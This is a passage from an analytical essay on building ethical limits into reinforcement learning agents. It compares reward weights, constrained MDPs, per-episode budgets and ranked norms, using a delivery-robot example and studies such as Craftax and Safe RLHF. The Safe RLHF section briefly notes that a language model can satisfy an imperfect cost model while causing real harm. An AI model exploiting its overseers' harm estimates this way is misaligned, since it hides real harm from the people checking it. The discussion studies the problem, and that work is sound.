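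| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Optimal when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: ignores the ethics | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Regimented: obeys the norm against hitting | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: takes the garbage to the wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The last threshold is 0.7, the weight at which 0.59 + 2.4w equals 1.43 + 1.2w. The researchers set the weight just above it, to 0.71, and trained an agent by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how good each action is in each state. The agent converged to the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

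For the delivery robot, full compliance means detouring on both blocks. The next policy on the hull takes only the second shortcut, which adds 4.5 in value and 0.9 in penalty, so any penalty weight above 5 guarantees compliance. The method works because the least possible penalty lies at a corner of the region of occupancies, where there is always a deterministic policy. A large enough weight moves the solution to that corner, and raising it further changes nothing. A tolerance of 1.9 puts the target partway along an edge, where any weight produces a penalty either above or below the target.

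The guarantee depends on the scale of the rewards. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) uses a later version of the game with ethical rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, so the weight has to exceed 7. At one point the article gives the final weight as 0.71, where it must mean 7.1. A weight of 0.71 would produce the agent that throws garbage at its neighbour, because on the new scale the unethical policy is optimal for every weight below 5.2.

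Changes to the task can have the same effect. If the delivery company doubles its task rewards because time has become more valuable, the robot's thresholds rise from 2 and 5 to 4 and 10. A robot with a weight of 6, which used to detour on both blocks, now takes the second shortcut. Under a constraint with a tolerance of 0, it would still detour on both. Someone therefore has to recompute the weight whenever the task changes. Computing the hull also requires a model of the environment.

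The 2022 article also says that constrained MDPs can't express an ordering between objectives like this one. This is true of a single problem with a limit chosen in advance, but a constrained MDP can express the ordering if one first finds the lowest achievable penalty and then uses it as the limit.

Whether to weight the ethical penalty in the reward or set a limit on it depends on how the agent should respond when acting ethically means giving up more reward. Suppose roadworks lower the reward for the detour on block 1 from −6 to −10. A robot with a weight of 3 used to detour there, but now it takes the shortcut, since −2 − 6 = −8 is better than −10. A robot with a tolerance of 1.9 still takes the shortcut half the time and accepts the extra delay. If the penalty measures a minor nuisance and the parcels contain urgent medicine, the first response is more sensible. If the residents have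 a right to a certain amount of quiet, the second is better, because the roadworks don't justify violating that right.

### Moral worth as the only reward

Another option is to leave out the task reward. *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of moral values, each of which can be positive (such as honesty), negative (such as greed) or neutral for a given agent. Each transition between states promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it unaffected. The reward for a transition is a set of four counts: good caused, harm caused, good undone and harm repaired.

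The agent scores harm and good separately. It first finds the policies that do the least harm, and among those it chooses the one that does the most good, so it never does harm for the sake of a greater good. Causing harm counts against a policy slightly more than repairing it counts in the policy's favor. Otherwise, a policy that broke something and repaired it would be rated the same as one that broke nothing.

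In the paper's example, a red policy does 3 units of good and 2 of harm, a green one does 2 of good and 2 of harm but repairs 1 of the harm, and a blue one does 2 of good and 1 of harm. The harm scores are 2 for red, 1 for blue, and slightly more than 1 for green, which differs from blue only by a small penalty on repaired harm. Blue therefore ranks first and red last, although red does the most good.

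This design gives the agent the separate moral reward that Knoks and Slavkovik ask for, and it needs no tolerance. But a delivery robot built this way would have no reason to deliver anything unless the developer listed prompt delivery as a positive value. Even then, if disturbing people promotes a negative value, the robot will detour on both blocks however urgent the parcel is, because no amount of good can outweigh any avoidable harm. The price of morality is also meaningless here, since there is no amoral objective to compare with.

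Stojanovski and colleagues also treat all values as equally important and leave rankings to future work. A step that promotes one negative value counts as one unit of harm whether it wakes somebody up or breaks their leg. With the ECAS penalties, a developer can assign a larger penalty to the broken leg.

### A test with seven developers

Svegliato and colleagues compared constraints with adjusted rewards in a user study. Seven experts in planning and robotics, who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics, received the model of the self-driving car and its city. The car had to reach the office from any starting place and could never drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. It could drive at high speed in light traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average.

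Each participant did this twice, in random order, once by changing the reward function and once by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance of the prima facie duties framework. With the framework, every participant produced a policy that was optimal for the task and averaged exactly one violation. With the reward function, most policies failed. Some were faster but broke the limit, and others kept within it but were slower than necessary. The mean development time was 24 minutes with the framework and 45 with the reward function.

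The result probably depends a good deal on the choice of requirement. "At most once on average" is a limit on an expected total, and the framework's tolerance sets such a limit directly. Changing the reward may not have been able to meet it exactly. On a trip along three city streets of equal length, for example, driving at normal instead of low speed in heavy traffic saves about 96 seconds per mile, while driving at high instead of normal speed in light traffic saves about 41. The best policy therefore breaks the rule in heavy traffic first. Heavy traffic has a probability of 0.2 on each street, so this uses 0.6 of the one violation allowed on average and leaves 0.4. Light traffic has a probability of 0.8, so the car should use the rest by speeding on one street half the time when traffic there is light. As with the robot, no reward function makes such a random policy the only best one.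 A trip along a single road needs no randomness, because breaking the rule in both kinds of traffic adds up to exactly one violation (0.8 + 0.2).

If the task had required full compliance, such as never exceeding the speed limit, a large penalty in the reward would have worked and the gap might have been much smaller. The participants also had to adjust the rewards by hand, without an algorithm like the one by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to find a suitable weight. The 21-minute difference in times amounts to 147 minutes across seven people, and two or three who got badly stuck could account for all of it. The study does show that people with no training in ethics can use the framework correctly when given precise requirements. It didn't test the harder job of deciding what the requirements should be.

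### Learning a policy under a limit

The linear programme needs the transition probabilities. An agent that doesn't know them has to learn by trial and error, and most methods for learning under a constraint do use the Lagrangian. These methods avoid the fallacy by changing the multiplier during training instead of keeping it fixed.

Suppose the robot's multiplier starts at 0. In each round, the robot finds the best policy for the current multiplier. The multiplier then rises by 0.3 times the amount by which the expected penalty exceeds the tolerance of 1.9, or falls by 0.3 times the shortfall. At first the robot takes both shortcuts, which exceeds the tolerance by 1, so the multiplier climbs in steps of 0.3 to 2.1. The robot then takes only the second shortcut, which is 1 below the tolerance, and the multiplier drops to 1.8. From then on, the multiplier alternates between 1.8 and 2.1, and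 the robot alternates between the two policies.

The right policy is the average of the two. The average penalty over all rounds is 1.96 after 100 rounds and 1.906 after 1,000. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind for goals that minimise any convex function of the occupancies. Such goals include keeping expected costs within limits and visiting all states as evenly as possible. For some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same optimal policies. But if one algorithm keeps adjusting the rewards and another keeps learning policies for them, and both are good enough, the average of the policies approaches a solution.

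To use the average, the company can store the policies and pick one at random before each run. Deploying only the last policy would be a mistake, because the robot's penalty would then be either 2.9 or 0.9, depending on when training stopped.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests making the policy itself converge by changing it slowly and the multiplier quickly, so that the multiplier has always nearly adjusted to the current policy. In a test with one state and two actions, where the optimal policy was to choose each action half the time, the policy converged when its step size shrank like 1/k and the multiplier's like 1/√k, with k the number of updates. With the step sizes swapped, the policy kept swinging between the two extremes. According to the post, nearly all papers that use two speeds for learning in constrained MDPs had them the wrong way round. Its author had not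 seen a complete proof that the recommended order always works, and was worried that convergence was slow even in such a simple case.

These updates don't require a model of the environment, because the agent can try out its current policy, estimate the value and expected penalty from what happens, and adjust the policy and the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline, does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each new policy close to the previous one. At each step, constrained policy optimisation, introduced in 2017, looks for the small policy change that most improves the estimated reward while keeping the estimated penalty within the limit. If the policy is already over the limit, it takes a step that only reduces the penalty. If the robot takes the first shortcut with probability 0.3 and can change this by at most 0.1 at a time, it would ideally move to 0.4 and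 then stop at 0.5, where the tolerance of 1.9 is used up. In practice, errors in the estimates can still make it overshoot.

If the robot learns on real streets, it causes real disturbance during training. In the example above, it broke the limit in each of its first seven rounds. If the multiplier starts at 6 instead of 0, the robot begins with both detours, takes the second shortcut once the multiplier falls below 5, and tries both shortcuts only after it drops below 2. Each change in the multiplier is 0.3 times the gap between the penalty and the tolerance, so as long as the multiplier stays below its starting value, the average penalty so far is below 1.9. However, deliveries stay slow for longer.

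Constrained learning has a theoretical advantage over a fixed weight, but noisy estimates and unstable multipliers can cancel it. In the MoralityGym benchmark, for example, agents with adjusted rewards did better than constrained learners.

### Harmlessness as a limit for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request can also be the most harmful one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, the raters have to weigh one against the other themselves, and nobody can tell afterwards how much weight they gave each.

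In Safe RLHF, a method that researchers at Peking University published in 2023, raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The language model then learned to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost within a limit, with a multiplier on the cost that rose when the limit was exceeded. In constrained MDP terms, the language model is the policy and the users' prompts are the starting states.

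The mix of prompts therefore matters just as the robot's start distribution does. If a developer adds thousands of harmless cooking questions to the training prompts, the average cost falls, and the same limit permits worse answers to dangerous prompts. Separate limits for different kinds of prompt would prevent this.

Another difficulty is that the cost model only estimates harm from examples, whereas the delivery robot's penalties are given. Training rewards the language model for any answer that the cost model rates as harmless, even if the rating is wrong. The language model can then keep the estimated cost within the limit while the real harm exceeds it. Adjusting the multiplier doesn't help, because the multiplier responds only to the estimated cost.

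## Compliance on average and compliance in every run

A tolerance usually limits the average penalty, so single runs can exceed it. With a tolerance of 1.9, the delivery robot's best policy takes the second shortcut on every run and the first on half of them. Its penalty is 2.9 on the runs where it takes both shortcuts, as a robot with no ethical constraint would, and 0.9 on the rest.

Suppose the city instead requires the total penalty in every run to stay within 1.9. The first shortcut has a penalty of 2, so the robot can't use it. Its best policy is then to take only the second shortcut, and the price of morality rises from 2 to 4, as it did under a ban on randomness.

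### Four kinds of limit

Let Z be the total discounted penalty of one run. A developer who chooses a limit τ can apply it to Z in at least four ways:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{expected cost:} \quad & \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \tau \\ \text{chance of a violation:} \quad & P(Z > \tau) \le \varepsilon \\ \text{average of the worst runs:} \quad & \min_b \left\{ b + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-b,\,0)] \right\} \le \tau \\ \text{cap on every run:} \quad & P(Z \le \tau) = 1 \end{aligned}$$

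The expression in the third line is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average penalty in the worst fraction α of runs. The best b is the penalty at which that fraction begins, and the other term adds the average excess above it. If α is 1, CVaR is the mean penalty over all runs. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the penalty of the worst run.

The table shows the robot's best policy under each limit, with τ at 1.9 and both ε and α at 0.1. The robot takes the second shortcut every time in all four cases.

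| Limit on | Runs with first shortcut | Value | Mean penalty | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 50% | −4.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Chance of a violation | 10% | −6.5 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 5% | −6.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Every run | 0% | −6.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A limit on the chance of a violation does not depend on how bad the violation is. Suppose the first shortcut passes a hospital, and its penalty is 200 instead of 2. Under this limit, the robot may still take the shortcut on one run in ten, while the limit on expected cost allows it on one run in 200 and the CVaR limit on one run in 2,000.

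In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) developed learning algorithms for limits on the chance of a violation and on CVaR. The linear programme for an ECAS can't handle these limits directly, because occupancies don't record which actions happen in the same run. For example, the robot described earlier that tosses one coin per run stays within a cap of 2, but its memoryless copy has the same occupancies and sometimes exceeds the cap by taking both shortcuts.

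### Recording the remaining budget

A cap on every run becomes an ordinary planning problem if each state also records how much of the allowance is left. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) updates this remaining budget z after each step by the rule

$$z' = \frac{z - c}{\gamma},$$

where c is the penalty just incurred and z starts at the limit. Dividing by the discount factor converts the budget into the next step's penalties at face value. If the robot reaches block 2 with 0.9 of its original allowance unspent, z is 1 there, which is enough for the second shortcut. Any state with z below zero is a forbidden state, so an ECAS can use its framework for forbidden states to enforce the cap.

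Suppose the cap is 2. If the robot takes the shortcut on block 1, it reaches block 2 with no budget left and has to detour, for a value of −7.4. If it detours on block 1, it reaches block 2 with a budget of about 2.2 and can take the shortcut there, for a value of −6.9. Dynamic programming now finds the better plan by working backwards, which it couldn't do when the state included only the block. The governor with a running tally, described earlier, had the same information but didn't plan ahead, so it used the whole budget on block 1.

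*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) counts damage in whole units and describes the enlarged problem as a stack of copies of the original, one for each remaining budget. Every unit of damage moves the agent down one copy, and in the bottom copy one more unit means failure. The paper shows that the agent needs to remember nothing about its past except its remaining budget. In *Saute RL* (2022), the starting budget is part of the first state, so one trained agent can work with different budgets. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) allows a separate budget for each kind of cost.

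The drawback is the number of states. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) notes that the agent has to learn what is safe for each possible budget. With whole-number penalties, no discounting and a cap of 10, that means 11 copies of every state, which is manageable. But if a robot crosses 30 blocks and the penalties are arbitrary numbers, different combinations of shortcuts can produce more than a billion totals. Choosing which shortcuts to take within a cap is the knapsack problem again, and randomising doesn't make it easier here, because a quiet run can't make up for a noisy one. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also cites hardness results for limits that must hold with certainty at every step.

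A cap may also be impossible to meet. Suppose the detour on block 1 has a 1% chance of waking somebody, with a penalty of 3. No policy can keep every run within 1.9, although a robot that always detours has an average penalty of only 0.03. In such cases, a limit on the chance of a violation, or on CVaR, is more practical.

### An experiment in a survival game

In August 2026, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether agents that comply on average also comply in each run. They used Craftax, a video game in which an agent gathers resources, develops tools and tries to survive. One play of the game is an episode. They defined three dilemmas in which breaking a rule helps the agent score:

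- *No Killing*: killing a cow, bat or snail is a violation. These animals are easy food, but the agent can grow plants instead.
- *Sustainability*: the agent may harvest eight units of wood per episode, and each further unit is a violation.
- *Proportional Force*: killing a hostile creature more than five tiles away is a violation, while closer kills count as self-defence.

The study compared four training methods. One penalizes each violation by subtracting 10 from the reward, and some versions also end the episode after the first or fourth violation. Another tries five penalty weights. A Lagrangian method limits the average number of violations per episode to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

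The remaining method scores each episode as a whole. If R is the game reward, v the number of violations and k the budget, the score is

$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v,$$

where σ is a smooth switch that is close to 1 for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. With a budget of one, an episode with a game reward of 34 scores about 33 if the agent kills once and about −2 if it kills twice. During training, the agent receives the change in this score at each step and observes its running totals, much as the robot observes its remaining budget. A stricter version with a budget of zero charges 10 per violation instead of 1.

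The researchers carried out 183 training runs across all the variants, three for each setting, and each run lasted a billion steps. They then tested every agent in the same environment, which counted violations without punishing them. The table compares three agents on No Killing, with about 2,400 test episodes for each.

| Training method | Mean game reward | Episodes with more than one kill | Mean kills in the worst tenth |
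|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with a budget per episode almost always kept to it. To check whether this was due to the running totals, the researchers also gave them to a weighted agent. In its worst tenth of episodes, that agent averaged 1.12 kills, compared with 1.18 for an ordinary weighted agent with a similar game reward, so the totals alone made little difference.

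The gap between the top two rows is small, and the paper's abstract overstates the contrast by saying that the Lagrangian agent "leaks past the same budget". That agent had a different limit, an average of 0.5, and was not trained to avoid a second kill in the same episode. The weighted agent is also a poor comparison. Singh and colleagues say the comparison favours it because its game reward is higher, but it killed almost twice as often per step as the other two, so one would expect more kills in its worst episodes.

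The difference is larger in Sustainability. At a game reward of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the agent with a budget of one and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. According to the paper, the agents exceeded one violation in 10% and 55% of episodes, respectively. The 10% is hard to reconcile with the 1.14, because if a tenth of all episodes had at least two violations, the worst tenth would average at least 2. Perhaps the 10% counts episodes with any violation, or one bad training run distorts the averages, since the paper reports that one Sustainability run collapsed. Proportional Force was a weak test, because even an agent without ethics almost never broke the rule.

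### Why averages can't separate the methods

When Singh and colleagues plotted mean game reward against mean violations, all four methods lay on roughly the same curve, as the researchers had expected. Both averages are weighted sums of occupancies, so weighted rewards can match or beat any pair of averages that a per-episode method reaches, though this may require mixing policies. The robot that tosses one coin per run and its memoryless copy occupy exactly the same point on such a graph, so only the penalties of individual runs distinguish them.

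This argument shows that a limit on every run can't do better than the curve, but it can do worse. Suppose the detour on block 1 has a reward of −8 instead of −6. With an average limit of 2, the robot can achieve a value of −5.6. With a limit of 2 on every run, its best policy is to take only the first shortcut, for a value of −7.4. Both policies have a mean penalty of 2, so the limit on every run lowers the value by 1.8 without reducing the total disturbance.

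In Craftax, the cap seemed to cause no extra loss of reward. The unconstrained agent had a mean game reward of 37.05 and killed an animal in 95% of episodes. Every method lost between 5.2 and 6.2 points of reward, or about 16%, when it avoided violations almost entirely. With a budget of one violation per episode, the capped agent lost 2.90 ± 1.06 and the Lagrangian agent lost 2.72 ± 1.70. These ranges are wide enough to hide a real difference. The loss may also have been small because a second kill added little reward in this game. Raising the budget from one to two and then four lowered the mean reward slightly, from 34.15 to 34.00 and 33.24, while kills in the worst tenth of episodes rose to 1.50 and 2.10.

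The study covers one game. It also doesn't test an agent trained with a CVaR limit or a hard cap like the one in *Saute RL*, and both would be closer alternatives to the per-episode budget than a limit on the average.

Singh and colleagues argue that ethical limits should apply to each episode because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. But good conduct doesn't undo harm within the same episode either. The agent with a budget of one killed cows in about half of its episodes (the paper gives both 48% and 56%), and it killed slightly more often per step than the Lagrangian agent. It spread the deaths more evenly without reducing them, and two cows killed in one episode are no worse off than two killed in separate episodes. A limit per episode makes more sense when harms in the same episode make each other worse. A forest may recover from losing eight trees but not thirteen,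 and somebody woken twice in a night suffers more than two people woken once each. Singh and colleagues agree that an average is the right target when violations in different episodes are interchangeable, as with an electricity budget.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Moral philosophers face a similar problem with absolute prohibitions, which forbid a kind of act, such as punishing an innocent person, however much good it would do. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how such a prohibition applies to an act that only *might* be of the forbidden kind. If the prohibition rules out any chance of punishing an innocent person, no court can convict anyone, but if it rules out only certain cases, it almost never applies. The obvious compromise is to count an act as wrong if its probability of breaking the rule is above some threshold t.

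Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, objected that two acts can each pass the threshold while the pair fails it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes their example. Two skiers on different slopes are each about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. Your moral theory allows you to kill deliberate attackers but never people who endanger others by accident, and you don't know which the skiers are. If each has an independent probability p of being innocent, the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

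$$1 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2.$$

If p is 8% and the threshold is 10%, you may shoot either skier alone. But shooting both has a 15.4% chance of killing at least one innocent person, so you may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately doesn't resolve this conflict if you can hit both skiers with one bullet. That single act exceeds the threshold, and it seems absurd that using two bullets would make shooting both permissible.

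Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately, because a prohibition rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than an 8% risk of being wrongly killed, so on their view you may shoot both. Huemer answers with the case of a soldier who can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, bombing a building whose 500 occupants have a 10% chance of all being innocent, or destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. With a threshold of 10% per person, only shooting the man is forbidden.

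The same case is a useful test of the four kinds of limit. The expected number of innocent deaths is 0.101 for shooting the one man, 50 for bombing the building and a million for destroying a city, so a limit on expected cost puts the options in a sensible order. A 10% limit on the chance of killing any innocent person rules out destroying a city, but it also forbids shooting the one man while allowing the building to be bombed.

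Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, accepts that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is permissible. He imagines someone who takes a dog to work, where one unknown colleague has an allergy that the dog would trigger only if the two got stuck in a lift together. Occasional trips are fine because the risk is tiny. If the dog's owner becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, the risk on each ride is the same, but the pattern is wrong. Tenenbaum thinks that committing to a pattern is a different act from any of its parts, and that moral rules can apply to it directly.

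Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, takes the opposite approach and judges each choice separately. He counts shooting both skiers with one bullet as two choices if you could have shot either one alone. If you could only shoot them together, it is one choice, and it exceeds the threshold. Tarsney admits this result is very counterintuitive but considers it the least bad position for an absolutist.

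Another option replaces thresholds with expected utility and caps how much good consequences can count. The Stanford entry attributes it to Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, among others. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100, however many are saved, and that killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Then an act certain to kill an innocent person is never justified, but one with up to a 10% risk of doing so can be.

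### What a budget over the whole plan changes

An ECAS applies its moral principle to the whole policy, so it avoids the conflict between judging two acts separately and judging them together. Under a cap of 2, the robot may take either shortcut but not both. Whether the marksman uses one bullet or two also doesn't matter, because the expected number of wrongful deaths is the same.

But the resulting advice can be strange and hard to defend to the people at risk. If the marksman may cause at most 0.1 wrongful deaths on average, the optimal policy is to shoot one skier and then shoot the other with probability 0.25, since 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.1. Whether the ten people on the other slope live then depends on a random number. If the policy can't be random, the marksman shoots one skier and lets the other avalanche happen.

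Huemer considered a limit on whole sequences of acts and rejected it. Suppose the chance of *ever* punishing an innocent person must stay below 10%, and courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below one in 10,000. If that probability is close to the maximum in a million convictions, about 100 innocent people go to prison, and at least one wrongful conviction is practically certain. The 10% limit would therefore prohibit the whole justice system. A limit on the average per trial avoids this because it doesn't become stricter as trials accumulate. But whoever sets that average accepts that the courts will punish some innocent people, which is what the absolutist wanted to rule out.

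He also points out that a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while another jury needs only 95%. Recording the remaining budget in the state has the same effect. With a cap of 2, a robot that has disturbed block 1 has to be quiet on block 2. This seems acceptable for noise, but a defendant shouldn't face a different standard of proof because of someone else's trial. In *Anton's Game*, Lazar (2016) lists the moral relevance of sunk costs among the questions raised by repeated risky decisions, and a spent budget is a sunk cost.

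A budget also needs a starting point and an end. Tarsney finds it implausible that one person may take a risk that another may not, merely because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget". If permission depends on past risks in this way, a delivery company could replace its robot halfway through the route and start again with a full budget.

The length of the period also affects how much value is lost. If the robot makes 1,000 deliveries a month under the average limit of 1.9, its monthly average will nearly always be between 1.8 and 2.0. By aiming for 1.8, the company could keep the monthly average below 1.9 in more than 99.9% of months and lose only 0.2 in value per run, whereas a cap on every run loses 2. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* makes the related argument that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value consistently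 when they think about a long series of decisions.

That argument works best when the total is what matters. A resident of block 1 experiences only what happens on her own street, not the company's monthly average. I think the budget should therefore be set for the people who bear the harm, for example by limiting the disturbance per household per night, whichever robot causes it. The state then has to record how much disturbance each household has already had. This makes the planning problem larger, but it prevents the company from resetting the budget by changing robots.

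## Conflicting duties, ranked norms and cases with no acceptable policy

If every household and every customer has its own limit, there may be no policy that meets them all. Svegliato and colleagues call an ECAS *realizable* if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle. A single principle can be too strict for any policy to satisfy, but the risk grows when a developer joins several principles with "and" to satisfy everyone. A policy then has to lie in the moral region of every principle, and those regions may have no policy in common.

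Suppose the delivery robot carries medicine. The residents want its expected disturbance penalty to stay within 0.9. The patients want few delays, so each detour also has a delay penalty of 1, discounted as usual, and they want the total delay penalty to stay within 0.5.

| Policy | Disturbance (limit 0.9) | Delay (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts | 2.9 | 0 |
| First shortcut only | 2 | 0.9 |
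| Second shortcut only | 0.9 | 1 |
| Both detours | 0 | 1.9 |

Each limit is easy to meet alone, but no fixed policy meets both, and randomising between policies doesn't help. The disturbance plus twice the delay is 2.9, 3.8, 2.9 and 3.8 for the four policies. A random policy scores a weighted average of these, so at least 2.9, while a policy within both limits would score at most 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.9. When a linear programme has no solution, the solver can usually return multipliers like the 1 and 2 used here, which give the developer a short proof to show both groups.

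The proof also shows that for any policy to pass, the residents' limit would have to rise by 1, or the patients' by 0.5, or both by part of those amounts. With limits of 1.9 and 0.5, exactly one policy passes. It always takes the second shortcut and takes the first shortcut at random half the time. Since that choice is random, requiring deterministic policies would make the system unrealizable again.

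Principles based on different theories can also contradict each other directly. In the earlier example of the bell on block 2, the Golden Rule principle forbids ringing the bell and the act-utilitarian principle requires it, both at a tolerance of 1.9. No policy is moral when the two principles are combined.

### Having no solution as a warning

In such cases, Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the moral implications of the system. The developer could then extend the task model or, if it is safe, adjust the ethical context. Extending the model is often better, because a new option may satisfy everyone. For example, the company could add handing urgent parcels to a cyclist, who is quick and quiet. Adjusting the ethical context is easier to abuse, since a developer can raise a penalty limit until some policy passes.

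Nashed and colleagues see the possibility of no solution as a benefit, because it gives developers a reason to ask whether an autonomous system is right for the job. When they added a risk of accidents to their lane-merging simulation, the Golden Rule principle had no solution at low tolerances, since in at least one state every action put someone at too much risk. The act-utilitarian principle always returns a policy, so developers never get this warning, even when the policy is unfit to deploy.

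This is a good argument for principles that can fail, but the warning helps only if the developer can find its cause. As earlier examples showed, the cause may be an error in a formula or a state the robot never needs to enter, and neither is a reason to cancel the robot. Testing the principles separately and then in pairs narrows down the cause, although three principles can conflict even if every pair is compatible.

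### When the agent has to act anyway

Unlike a developer, who can postpone a launch, a robot on the street can't postpone its next action. Suppose the robot is on block 2 when a crowd comes out of a school. Driving on has a penalty of 3, and standing still has a penalty of 4 because it blocks a wheelchair ramp. Both penalties exceed the tolerance of 1.9, so no policy from here is moral. If the software then returns nothing, the robot presumably stands still, which is the worse option.

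*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* criticises ECAS on this point and offers a method that always returns the best policy available. The two positions are compatible, because the ECAS position concerns the decision to deploy and the paper's concerns emergencies after deployment. A developer can refuse to launch a robot unless it has a moral policy for its normal deliveries, and still give it a way to choose between bad options in an emergency. That choice requires a ranking of the policies that fail, which the labels "moral" and "immoral" don't provide.

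The simplest fallback is to loosen the tolerance to the lowest achievable penalty, which is 3 in this example, so the robot drives on. With several limits, somebody has to decide which one to loosen. For the robot with the medicine, the smallest total increase is 0.5, all of it on the patients' limit. But this result depends on the units. If delay were scaled so that a detour had a penalty of 10 instead of 1, the patients' limit would have to rise by 5, and loosening the residents' limit by 1 would be the smaller increase.

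A limit that adjusts to circumstances also gives a company an incentive to make them worse, because doing so loosens the limit. If the company leaves the detour on block 2 out of the task model, the lowest achievable disturbance rises from 0 to 0.9, and the tolerance rises with it. The company could not loosen an absolute prohibition this way, because a prohibition has no tolerance to raise.

A strict ranking of the norms avoids the problem of units. The software first brings the policy as close as possible to the limit of the top norm. It does the same for the next norm without worsening the result for the first, then maximises value. If the residents come first, the robot takes only the second shortcut, with a disturbance of 0.9 and a delay of 1. If the patients come first, it also takes the first shortcut half the time, which lowers the delay to 0.5 and raises the disturbance to 1.9. Each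 step is a linear programme, so this is not much harder than solving an ordinary ECAS.

The drawback is that the ranking ignores how much is at stake. If the residents come first and their tolerance is 0, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of waking somebody justifies any delay to the medicine.

### Suspending a norm at a cost

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) let an agent temporarily suspend a norm at a penalty. They write each norm as a formula in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "until". An existing method finds the policy with the highest probability of satisfying all the formulas. But if the norms can't all hold, that probability is zero for every policy, so a careful policy scores the same as a reckless one.

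The method lets the agent choose at every step whether to keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm leaves that step out of the record used to check compliance, but adds a penalty equal to the norm's weight, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The agent looks for a policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

They tested this on a simulated vacuum cleaner with four weighted norms: keeping the rooms clean (weight 1), not talking to people who are speaking (5), avoiding damage to itself (200), and not letting people get injured (40,000). The table shows the violation costs of the vacuum cleaner's options.

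| Situation | Leave the mess | Vacuum it | Warn the person, then leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle that evaporates in three steps | 2.97 | 200 | – |
| Broken glass, warning impossible | at least 5,001 | 200 | – |
| Broken glass, person on the phone | at least 5,001 | 200 | 103.96 |

The robot waits for the puddle to dry because vacuuming water would damage the robot, while three steps of dirty floor carry a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. If it can't warn anyone about the glass, it vacuums it, because the person has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step, which makes the expected penalty 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,000 per step. If it can give a warning, it interrupts the phone call and leaves the glass on the floor forever.

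These choices seem reasonable, except perhaps the last, which depends on the discount factor. A floor that stays dirty forever has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the expected cost of interrupting the call adds 3.96. With a discount factor of 0.995, the total would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. They considered using the average cost per step, but a temporary violation would not affect that average over an endless run.

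Svegliato and colleagues object that this approach can't guarantee ethical behaviour, because the weights determine both how well the agent does its task and how well it complies. The weights do play both roles in the vacuum cleaner example, where cleaning is itself a norm with a weight of 1. But the method also allows a separate task reward, which the agent would maximise only after minimising violations. An ECAS guarantees compliance only if a compliant policy exists, whereas Kasenberg and Scheutz designed their method for cases where none does.

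A more practical problem is the size of the model. With ten norms, every ordinary action has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, one for each combination of norms kept and suspended, and the number of states grows too.

### Trolley problems as a test of ranked norms

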